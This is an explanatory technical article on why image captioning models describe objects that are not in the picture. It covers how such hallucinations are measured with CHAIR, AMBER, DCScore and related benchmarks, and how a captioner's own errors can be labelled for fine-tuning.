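# Reducing hallucinations in image captioning models by fine-tuning them on their own errors

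## Why captioning models describe things that are not there

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and writes a description of it. These captions make picture collections searchable and supply training data for other vision models. They also contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. For example, a caption for a photo of a lone skier on a slope may add a chairlift and a crowd of spectators. One way to reduce hallucinations is to find the errors in a trained captioner's own captions and use them to train it further.

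Stronger models make fewer such errors but still make them. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, had people check sentences from a range of captioning models. They found errors in 6.5 percent of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6 percent of those from ShareGPT, an older model. A long caption has many sentences, so the share of captions with an error is higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, asked Gemini-3-Pro for detailed descriptions and found at least one error in 26 percent of the captions for nature photographs and 90 percent of those for film posters. They chose images likely to cause errors, so rates for everyday images are probably lower.

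### How a captioner works

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes an early neural captioner, Show and Tell, which joined an image-recognition network to a small recurrent network that wrote the text. Today's captioner is usually a general vision-language model (a language model joined to an image encoder) prompted to describe an image.

The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, an open model, the connector was a single trainable matrix, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The model's successor, LLaVA-1.5, is still a common test case in hallucination research. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, uses a small neural network as its connector. The resulting patch vectors join the language model's input next to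 the word vectors, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

The captioner writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the caption so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the caption, and repeats until it picks an end marker.

Developers typically train such a model in two stages, which *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) lays out. They first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, on a large collection of images with captions and prompts like "Describe this image". Then they train the connector and the language model together on more varied instructions. Both stages aim to make the reference text probable. For a reference caption with tokens y₁ to y_K, training maximises the sum over k of

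log P(yₖ | image, prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁),

an objective that *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the only one in the standard recipe.

That sum does not depend on how the model arrived at the right word. If captions of kitchens nearly always mention a table, a model that has learned to predict a table in any kitchen scores well whether or not the patch vectors show one. The sum also takes the earlier words of the reference caption as given, but when the model captions a new picture, it continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

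### Kinds of hallucination

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied captions that name an object absent from the scene, such as the skier's chairlift. This is object hallucination, and most of the measuring and training since then has dealt with it. Other errors concern things that are in the picture:

- Attribute: the caption calls a red jacket blue.
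- Count: LLaVA-1.5 gives the number of dwarfs in front of Snow White as seven when the picture shows six, an example from Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*.
- Relation: the caption puts a cup on top of a laptop that it stands beside.
- Text in the image: the caption turns a "STOP" sign into "SHOP". The annotation guide in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) also files a misread printed number here, and keeps the count category for things the model has to count.

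The most common type of error depends on the picture. In the captions that Wang and colleagues checked, the errors were mostly wrong spatial relations for film frames and posters, misread text for screenshots and charts, and wrong colours and categories for nature photographs. Attribute errors were the largest group for many of the captioners that Saito and colleagues tested. A method that checks only for absent objects will miss all of these errors.

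### Objects that usually appear together

The best-documented cause is co-occurrence, the tendency of certain objects to appear together. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) tests this directly with photographs that contain a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and reports that the model frequently names the missing objects anyway. The learned expectation that these objects accompany a table is usually called a language prior.

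Ren and colleagues tested for the prior by running LLaVA-1.5 with and without the image. For the dwarfs, the model answered "seven" both times. On yes/no questions about objects, removing the image changed the model's word probabilities much less when its answer was a hallucination (a divergence of 0.46) than when it was correct (1.20).

Their other piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and tested its image encoder alone, which correctly judged whether the object was present 83 percent of the time. They conclude that the encoder had the information and the language model overrode it. But if "present" counts as the positive answer, the precision (84 percent) and recall (98 percent) they report imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of those cases, so always answering "present" would have scored almost as well. The test shows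 that the encoder detects objects that the full model reported as absent, but it provides little evidence about objects the full model invented, which are the ones that matter in a caption.

Captioning models learn verbal habits in training because those habits are usually right, so a word that depends little on the image is not necessarily wrong. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted the words of LLaVA-1.5's captions by how much they depended on the image, and found that the words insensitive to it included most of the hallucinated objects and also most of the correct ones.

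Newer models have the same weakness. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to erase one of two objects that normally appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and then asked models about the erased object. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct 64.5 percent. Some questions are worded in a way that encourages the wrong answer, for instance by including the fact that skateboards typically have four wheels, so these scores reflect the effects of both co-occurrence and the prompt.

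### Prompts that presuppose an object

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate those effects. They started with varied photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each photograph, they listed the objects present, using either COCO's human labels or an object detector, and checked the list with a second detector and, in unclear cases, a vision-language model. They then chose three objects: one that is present, an absent one picked at random, and an absent one that fits the scene. To find the absent object that fits, they scored each absent object by its pointwise mutual information with the objects present. For two objects a and b, this is log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], which is positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance.

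For a baseball scene, the three objects are a bat, which is in the image, a statue, which is absent and unrelated to the scene, and a baseball cap, which is absent but plausible. The first three questions are about whether each object is in the image. The fourth assumes the cap is there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A correct answer must say that there is no cap, and a language model checks whether it does. The benchmark has 3,000 images for each of the two object lists. The accuracies below, in percent, cover both lists.

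| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Absent object taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 does well at plain recognition. Molmo-7B-D does worse, scoring 76.5 percent on unrelated absent objects from the detector's list. When the absent object is plausible, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy falls close to chance, and when the question assumes the object is present, LLaVA-1.5 almost always answers as if it were.

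The exact sizes of these drops are somewhat uncertain for two reasons. A model that guesses gets half of the yes/no questions right, but guessing gives no such baseline on the presupposition question, so part of the last drop comes from the format. Qwen2-VL also settled the unclear cases, so its own mistakes may have entered the answer key and inflated its score. The differences between causes within each model are large enough that their order holds despite both problems.

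Errors caused by prompt wording seem easier to fix than those caused by learned knowledge. Khayatan and colleagues report that the newer Qwen3-VL scored 81.6 percent on the presupposition questions. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 300 items they wrote so that the picture, a misleading text and common knowledge each point to a different answer. In most of the models, learned knowledge caused more of the wrong answers than the misleading text did. The text had substantially less influence on larger models, while the influence of learned knowledge fell much less. Learned knowledge is also the bigger worry for captioning because the prompt "Describe this image" doesn't presuppose any object.

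### The pull of the text already written

Captioning models are much more likely to describe absent objects when the prompt asks for detail. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* using CHAIR-s, the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object. InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, scored 3.1 percent with the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image" and 60.9 percent with "Provide a detailed description of the image".

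Some of that rise is automatic, since a caption that names more objects has more chances to name a wrong one. But the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 2.4 to 27 percent, so each object named in a long caption is also less likely to be in the image. Short prompts do not solve the problem for every model. mPLUG-Owl scored 60.6 percent on the same short prompt and 71.4 percent on the long one.

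Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) investigated whether length itself causes this. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square of about a third of its area. In another, they included two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. They suggest that the model has to stay consistent with the existing text, avoid repeating it, and still describe the image completely, so when it runs out of objects it can recognise, it adds plausible ones. The experiments measured the position of hallucinations rather than their number, so they support this explanation but do not prove it.

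They also gave each image five different prompts. Only about 30 percent of the hallucinations were objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. Most of the errors therefore recurred across prompts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to find them again and train on them.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) showed that the lower attention to the image for hallucinated words, a popular rival explanation for hallucination, is largely an artefact of their position in the caption. The language model gives less weight to the image patches for all words as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects come later, so their average is lower. At the same position, hallucinated objects got as much attention as correct ones, often more. The image's influence on the words themselves may still fade. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang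 and colleagues, 2026) compared generation with and without visual input and found that dependence on the image decays over the response, and that hallucinations come in clusters. Such clusters would be expected if each invented object becomes part of the context for the next.

### Errors that start in the image encoder

*Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many hallucinations in short answers begin with the vision encoder rather than the language model. Xu and colleagues tested this by intervening on the encoder and measuring accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder cut accuracy from 84.2 percent to between 73.9 and 82.2, and a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4. These results are good evidence that visual quality matters for such questions, but weaker evidence about long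 captions, where Xu and colleagues expect language priors to matter more.

If the patch vectors contain a detail that the language model does not use, further training can teach the model to use it, but if the vectors lack the detail, training the language model alone can at best teach it to leave the detail out.

### Fine-tuning a finished captioner

Post-hoc fine-tuning means changing the weights of an already trained captioner, or a small set of added parameters, in response to errors in its output. Khayatan and colleagues instead use "post-hoc" for methods that involve no training. Changes to decoding alter how the software picks each token but not the weights. Ren and colleagues, for example, lower the probability of tokens that are nearly as probable without the image. Editing also leaves the captioner unchanged, and uses a separate tool, such as Woodpecker, to check the finished caption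 and rewrite it. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start, but the resulting model can write captions without a second run or an extra checker.

A few terms recur in all the training methods. The policy is the captioner being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reference model is a frozen copy of the captioner from before this training. A reward is a numerical score for a generated caption, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make captions with high rewards more probable.

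A policy trained only to maximise reward can lose its ability to write fluently. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a captioner whose reward counts only objects may end up writing bare lists of them. The common safeguard is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model and is zero when the two agree. Training maximises the reward minus λ times this divergence, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

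Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the resources needed for training. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. Khayatan and colleagues used such adapters on the language model in their method, HalluVL-DPO. Nguyen and colleagues trained even fewer parameters, mainly 20 vectors placed in front of the prompt, and froze all of InstructBLIP. Adding parameters to a frozen model also saves the memory a second model would need, because the captioner without the added parameters serves as the reference model.

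## Measuring hallucination and coverage in captions

To find out whether fine-tuning worked, a developer compares the captioner's errors on the same test images before and after training. The number of errors alone can be misleading, because a captioner can make fewer false statements just by saying less. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure both how much of the caption is false and its coverage, or recall, which is how much of the image it describes.

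### CHAIR

Before 2018, researchers mostly scored a caption by its similarity to captions that people had written for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues showed that a caption with a hallucination can score higher than a correct one. For a photo of a woman talking on a cell phone, one model's caption said she was sitting on a bench, which was not in the picture. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. Training models directly on CIDEr often increased hallucination. It raised the CIDEr score of a model called TopDown from 1.08 to 1.17, but it also raised the share of the model's captions that mentioned an absent object from 8.4 to 13.6 percent.

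Their own measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR-i = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues limited the count to the 80 object categories that COCO labels. Software splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map words to categories, so "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

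The list of objects in the image combines COCO's labels with the objects named in COCO's human-written captions. Either source alone produced too many false alarms. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and caption writers leave out many of the objects in a scene.

### Three captions of one image

Suppose that a photo shows a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a handbag, and that there are three captions for it. Let TP be the number of real objects a caption names, FP the number of absent objects it names, and FN the number of real objects it leaves out. Then

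precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is 1 minus CHAIR-i, as long as both use the same count.

| Caption | Objects named | CHAIR-i | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | person, dog, bench, bicycle, clock, car | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| B | person, dog | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | person, dog, bench, bicycle | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

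Caption A names six objects, two of which are not in the image, so its CHAIR-i is 2/6. It names four of the five objects that are in the image, so its recall is 4/5. Captions B and C both get a perfect CHAIR score, although C describes twice as much. If one training method turned A into B and another turned A into C, both would get the same CHAIR score, but the second would get higher recall and F1.

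F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is a choice. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses the more general form

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where a β below 1 gives precision more weight. At β = 1, this is F1, and A beats B by 0.73 to 0.57. At β = 0.5, B beats A by 0.77 to 0.69. Caption C wins both times. Readers disagree about the right weight too: Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of blind and partially sighted people in which some preferred coverage and others correctness. It is safer to report precision and recall separately and use F1 only as a summary.

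The result also depends on whether repeated mentions count and on how captions are combined. If caption A mentions the dog three times, counting every mention gives a CHAIR-i of 2/8, or 0.25, while counting distinct objects still gives 0.33. Repetition therefore improves the score when every mention counts. Pooling the objects from A, B and C gives 2 absent objects out of 12, or 17 percent, while averaging the three captions' scores gives 11 percent. These choices are all valid, but a comparison has to make the same ones throughout.

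### What CHAIR misses

CHAIR checks only objects in its 80 categories. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, give the example of a caption that lists scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, where CHAIR checks only the scissors. CHAIR also misses errors because of its synonym list. Both "duck" and "goose" map to "bird", so a caption that calls a goose a duck counts as correct. For a picture of a child playing the drums, the caption "A man playing the guitar" gets a perfect score, because the list treats "man" and "child" as synonyms and does not include guitars.

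Missing annotations cause the opposite error, in which CHAIR counts a real object as hallucinated. If COCO's annotators had overlooked the bicycle in the invented photo, caption C would have a CHAIR-i of 0.25 even though it is entirely correct.

Mistakes about colours, counts, positions or text in the image do not affect CHAIR either. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had people mark every hallucination in 146 responses, including image descriptions and short answers, from each of several models. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated objects in 31 percent of its responses and had a hallucination of some kind in 61 percent.

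Evaluation settings differ between papers. A common protocol, which *Look Carefully* (2026) follows, is to give the model 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) words the prompt slightly differently and allows up to 512 new tokens. *What if...?* (2024) sets the maximum length at 64, which cuts off the later part of a long caption, where hallucinations are most common.

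A rough calculation shows how strongly CHAIR-s depends on caption length. If each object in a caption had the same independent probability p of being absent, a caption with n objects would contain at least one absent object with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each object mentioned has an independent 5 percent chance of being hallucinated, the chance that a caption contains at least one hallucination is 10 percent with two objects, 37 percent with nine and 60 percent with eighteen. Real errors are not independent, since they tend to cluster, but the chance still rises with the number of objects. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, found that InstructBLIP had a CHAIR-s of only 1.4 percent in a standard test, far better than its rivals, but its captions averaged just 2.3 words and 0.8 objects.

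How the software picks each token also affects the score. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, measured a CHAIR-s of 33.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and 42.0 percent with random sampling. That gap is larger than the improvement from any of the four methods they tested on this model with greedy decoding.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhong and colleagues report a CHAIR-s of 49.0 percent and a CHAIR-i of 13.3 percent, while *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 47.8 and 25.3 percent. The CHAIR-s scores nearly agree, but the CHAIR-i scores differ by a factor of almost two, more than sampling error could explain. Anyone testing a fine-tuned captioner should rerun the original model with identical settings instead of copying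 its score from a paper.

A very low CHAIR score can be a sign that the captioner has broken. Zhong and colleagues study methods that change a model's attention during generation, without any training. When they applied one of these to too many layers of LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-s fell from 49.0 to 1.1 percent, the best score in the paper. But F1 also fell, from 77.9 to 30.3, and Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, fell from 0.60 to 0.036, because the model was repeating itself almost endlessly.

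### Benchmarks that change the object count

Several benchmarks keep the basic idea of CHAIR and change the images, the vocabulary or the set of scores.

| Benchmark | Images | Objects it can count | Measures coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | often 500 from COCO | 80 categories | no |
| OpenCHAIR | about 5,000 generated images | about 2,400 types | no |
| CCEval | 100 from Visual Genome | any that GPT-4 extracts | yes |
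| AMBER | 1,004 newly annotated images | all those in its annotations | yes |
| Object HalBench | 300 image-prompt pairs from COCO | 80 categories | no |

**OpenCHAIR** removes the fixed vocabulary. Ben-Kish and colleagues had a language model write captions in the style of COCO but with more unusual objects, and had an image generator turn each caption into a picture. They then removed the 3 percent of pairs that did not match or were of poor quality. To test a captioner, software extracts the objects mentioned in its description of each picture, and a language model judges from the original caption whether the picture contains them. The score is the share of these objects that the language model judges absent.

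They checked more than 400 of these decisions by hand for each benchmark. OpenCHAIR's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to present and absent objects, was between 0.93 and 0.95 depending on the captioner, compared with 0.77 to 0.90 for CHAIR. OpenCHAIR's weakness is that the original caption is too short to mention everything the generator drew, so a captioner can lose points for correctly describing an object the caption leaves out.

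*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses real photographs. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and an algorithm pairs them with the most similar objects from reference captions and an object detector. ALOHa uses the similarity of each pair in place of CHAIR's synonym list. It found 13.6 percent more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on COCO images, and 30.8 percent more on nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside COCO's categories.

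In CCEval, Zhai and colleagues dealt with length by prompting models for detailed captions of about 100 words. GPT-4 then compared the objects in each caption with those annotated in the image. Besides CHAIR, they reported coverage, caption length and the number of objects. InstructBLIP named about eight objects per caption instead of 0.8, and its CHAIR-s was 72 percent. The images were different too, so length does not account for the whole change. Even at this length, none of the four models covered more than 34 percent of the annotated objects.

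Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated their own images instead of relying on COCO, which many models have seen in training. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background ones such as the floor, and also objects that are absent but that a model would be likely to imagine. The prompt is simply "Describe this image." AMBER then gives four scores:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, averaged over captions.
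- Cover is the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions, which is recall.
- Hal is the share of captions with at least one absent object, the same idea as CHAIR-s.
- Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely hallucinations.

If annotators had listed the car but not the clock as a likely hallucination, caption A would have a Cog of 1/6. A high Cog suggests that the captioner relies on which objects usually appear together.

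The results show why one score is not enough. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent) but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6 percent). It also covered 67 percent of the objects, compared with 49 percent for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V was more accurate per object, but it described more objects, so more of its captions contained at least one mistake. AMBER also has a vocabulary limit, because it discards nouns that appear nowhere in its annotations. This removes words like "distance" and "side", but also any invented object that the annotators did not think of.

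Object HalBench, which many fine-tuning papers use, makes smaller changes. Yu and colleagues added eight different prompts for detailed descriptions to make the results more stable. According to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), the benchmark has 300 image-prompt pairs, and a GPT model extracts the objects. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) points out that the benchmark still covers only the 80 COCO categories.

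Its caption-level rate also has two versions. One divides by all captions, the other only by captions that mention at least one COCO object. If 60 of 300 captions contain an absent object and 100 mention no COCO object, the first rate is 20 percent and the second is 30 percent. The first rate falls when a captioner becomes vague, so the second is better for a model whose captions may have become shorter.

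Counting only hallucinated objects can affect conclusions about fine-tuning. On Object HalBench, Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned captioner hallucinated in slightly fewer responses than GPT-4V (12.2 against 13.6 percent). When people checked for hallucinations of every kind, they found them in 55.5 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses and 45.9 percent of GPT-4V's. The human comparison used only 146 responses per model, so it does not establish which model is better, but it does not support the object-based ranking.

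### Recent figures and sampling error

Zhong and colleagues ran CHAIR on four open models in 2026, using 500 COCO images, greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. The last column below is a rough estimate of recall, calculated from their CHAIR-i and F1 assuming both use the same count. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 13.3 | 77.9 | 71 |
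| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8 | 12.5 | 78.9 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.6 | 8.3 | 76.5 | 66 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 25.8 | 6.7 | 76.8 | 65 |

The newer models hallucinate much less than LLaVA-1.5, but they also seem to name fewer of the objects on COCO's list, and their F1 is no better. They may be describing things that aren't on the list, which this test cannot measure. On OpenCHAIR's wider vocabulary, 29 percent of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named were counted as hallucinations, more than twice its CHAIR-i. Some of these will be real objects missing from the short reference captions.

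These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger captioners have since appeared. For those, the share of sentences with an error is a better measure than a count limited to 80 object types. Saito and colleagues found that share to be 6.5 percent for GPT-5.

With 500 images, all of these scores have a considerable margin of error. If a captioner's true rate is p and the test uses n images, the 95 percent margin for CHAIR-s is about

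1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A rate of 50% measured on 500 images has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 images. The difference between two captioners tested on separate sets of 500 images has a wider margin of 6.2 points.

Many published differences are smaller than this. Zhong and colleagues compare four ways of changing the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B. All four clearly improve on the unmodified model's 49.0 percent, but their scores, between 29.8 and 31.8, are too close for the test to rank them. On Qwen2.5-VL, the best method lowers CHAIR-s from 33.6 to 28.4. That 5.2-point gap is smaller than the 5.7-point margin that would apply to separate samples. They also tuned each method's settings before reporting its result. If they used the test images for tuning, every method would look somewhat better than it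 is.

Using the same images for both captioners helps, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the images on which they differ then matter. Let b be the number of images where only the old captioner hallucinates, and c the number where only the new one does. The improvement is (b − c)/n, and its 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 500 images, b = 60 and c = 40, the improvement is 4 points and the margin is 3.9, which is just enough evidence of a real improvement. Papers rarely publish b and c, but anyone who has both sets of captions can count them. For CHAIR-i and F1, researchers usually estimate the margin by resampling whole images at random many times and measuring the spread of the difference. Resampling single objects would make the margin look too small, because errors in the same caption are related.

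### Checking a caption claim by claim

Object counts leave out most of the content of a detailed caption. The alternative is to split the caption into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately against the image. "A man in a red jacket sits beside a brown dog" contains at least five: there is a man, he wears a jacket, the jacket is red, he sits beside a dog, and the dog is brown. If the jacket is blue, one claim is false and the other four still count as correct.

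Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a score called DCScore, which has three steps:

1. **Split.** GPT-4o divides each sentence of the caption into claims. It gives similar objects separate names, such as cat 1 and cat 2, so that each colour or position stays with the right object. It also marks claims that do not directly describe the picture, such as an inference about the scene. People split the reference caption in the same way.
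2. **Match.** GPT-4o decides which of the caption's claims appear in the reference caption or follow from it.
3. **Verify.** GPT-4o looks at the image and answers yes or no to whether each claim is correct.

Let P be the caption's claims, T those that GPT-4o verified as correct, O the claims in the reference, and Q the caption's claims that match the reference. Let E be the correct extras, which are in T but not in Q. With vertical bars for the number of claims in a set, the two scores are

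precision = |T| / |P|

recall = (|Q| + |E|) / (|O| + |E|).

Suppose a caption makes 8 claims. Six are correct, and 4 of those match claims in a reference that has 10. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75. The 2 correct claims missing from the reference are added to both the matches and the reference total, so recall is (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.50, instead of 4/10. F1 is then 0.60. DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for all claims and one for only those that describe the picture directly.

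Giving credit for extras makes sense because no reference caption mentions everything, but it also rewards padding. If the same caption had 20 correct extras instead of 2, its recall would rise to 24/30, or 0.80, though it would still cover only 4 of the 10 things in the reference. A captioner that learned in training to pad its captions with trivial truths would score well on this measure, so |Q|/|O| is worth reporting too.

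To compare DCScore with other measures, Ye and colleagues had experienced annotators rate 500 captions from different models. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each measure and the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | similarity of wording to reference captions | 0.05 |
| FaithScore | share of claims that are correct | 0.19 |
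| METEOR | similarity of wording to reference captions | 0.36 |
| FLEUR | whole caption, graded by a model | 0.42 |
| DCScore | precision and recall of claims | 0.66 |

FaithScore also splits captions into claims but measures only precision. Its low correlation with the ratings suggests that splitting is not enough, and that raters care about what a caption leaves out. The comparison somewhat favours DCScore, since raters judged captions as a whole and a measure of hallucination alone was unlikely to predict their ratings well. DCScore's correlation of 0.66 means that it accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratings, so it is more useful for comparing captioners over many images than for judging a single caption.

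Whether a person or a model writes the reference captions matters little, provided they are detailed. The correlation was 0.66 with human-written references and 0.65 with references from GPT-4o, but it fell to 0.55 with short COCO-style captions. A developer with no budget for human references can therefore use a strong model's captions with little loss of accuracy. These results depend on how reliably GPT-4o verifies claims, a concern that applies to model judges in general.

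DeCapBench applies DCScore to 400 images with detailed captions from the ImageInWords dataset. Its ranking of 13 models agreed closely with the votes of people who compared pairs of image descriptions online (a rank correlation of 0.90). LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.5 and GPT-4o scored 53.4. DeCapBench and CHAIR can give conflicting results. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of caption pairs called CSR, its CHAIR-s improved from 47.8 to 15.7 percent, but its DeCapBench score fell from 24.5 to 23.7.

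A combined score like this does not show whether the captioner invented more or left out more. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) separately reports the average numbers of hallucinations and missing facts per caption, on 160 images with human-written references. Gemini-3-Pro first lists the differences between the caption and the reference, then checks the disputed and additional claims against the image. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. This avoids penalizing correct details that the reference lacks, but it also fails to count guesses that the image neither supports nor rules out, such as a dog's name.

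Errors also differ in importance. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025), GPT-4o gives each hallucination a severity score, with 5 for an invented object that is clearly absent, and adds up the scores for each caption. Like a plain count, this total falls when captions get shorter, so it needs to be reported with a measure of coverage.

### What to report

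A comparison of a captioner before and after fine-tuning should include at least:

- CHAIR-i, CHAIR-s, recall and F1 for the same set of captions
- the average number of words and objects per caption, and Distinct-1 to detect repetition
- claim-level precision and recall as separate figures, on a few hundred images with detailed references
- the 95 percent margin for each difference, calculated from paired images
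- the prompt, token limit, decoding method, list of test images and counting rule, along with the exact version of any model that extracts or checks claims

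## Finding the errors to train on

A benchmark score measures how often a captioner hallucinates, but training the captioner also requires labels that show which captions are wrong, and preferably which words in them. Mistakes in these labels do more harm than mistakes in a test. If a training label wrongly marks a real bicycle as a hallucination, the captioner learns to stop mentioning bicycles. A test that makes the same mistake usually makes it for both captioners being compared, so it distorts the comparison less.

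### Lists of objects

Labeling errors takes the least work when people have already annotated the images. Software extracts the objects a caption names, as CHAIR does, and marks each one that is missing from the image's list of annotated objects. Nguyen and colleagues did this with COCO's object labels. For Visual Genome, a dataset of more crowded scenes, they added the objects named in its reference descriptions.

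This check takes very little compute, so it can run on every caption the model writes during training. However, it has the same gaps as CHAIR, and it limits training to annotated images, which may look quite different from the developer's own.

An object detector can produce a list of objects for any image. Nguyen and colleagues tried YOLOv8x and YOLOv11x, which recognise only COCO's 80 categories, and kept detections with a confidence above 0.7. A high cut-off removes most false detections but also loses more real objects. If the detector misses a bicycle, a caption's correct mention of it is labelled as a hallucination. If the detector finds a clock that is not there, a caption's mention of that clock is labelled as correct.

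Open-vocabulary detectors are not tied to a list of categories. One of them, Grounding-DINO, takes the name of any object and returns the matching regions of the image with a confidence score. Khayatan and colleagues combined it with a vision-language model to build the answer key for HalluScope:

1. COCO's labels or Florence-2, a model that names and locates objects, supply the candidate objects.
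2. Grounding-DINO searches the image for each candidate. If it returns no region, the object counts as absent. If its score is above a threshold, the object counts as present.
3. For the remaining candidates, which have low scores, a vision-language model answers whether the object is there.

In the baseball scene, the first step listed a baseball cap that was not in the picture, and the later steps removed it. Detectors can therefore also report plausible objects that are not there, which makes a single detector a risky source of labels for this kind of error.

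The larger model runs only on unclear cases, which saves compute. But it never checks cases where Grounding-DINO found nothing, so a small cup that the detector missed stays on the list of absent objects. A developer labeling captions this way could take the candidates from the caption itself and also send every "absent" result to the larger model. This would take more compute but mark fewer real objects as absent.

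### Errors marked by people

People can mark every kind of error, including wrong relations and attributes. An early dataset of this kind is M-HalDetect, which Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built from 4,000 COCO images. They sampled four detailed descriptions of each image from InstructBLIP, 16,000 in all. Ten annotators, who had first passed a training course with at least 85 percent accuracy, marked stretches of text with one of four labels:

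- **Accurate:** the objects exist, and their descriptions and relations are correct.
- **Inaccurate:** an object is absent, its description is wrong, or an interpretation of the scene is implausible.
- **Analysis:** the text is a subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the mood of a scene.
- **Unsure:** the annotator cannot choose one of the other three.

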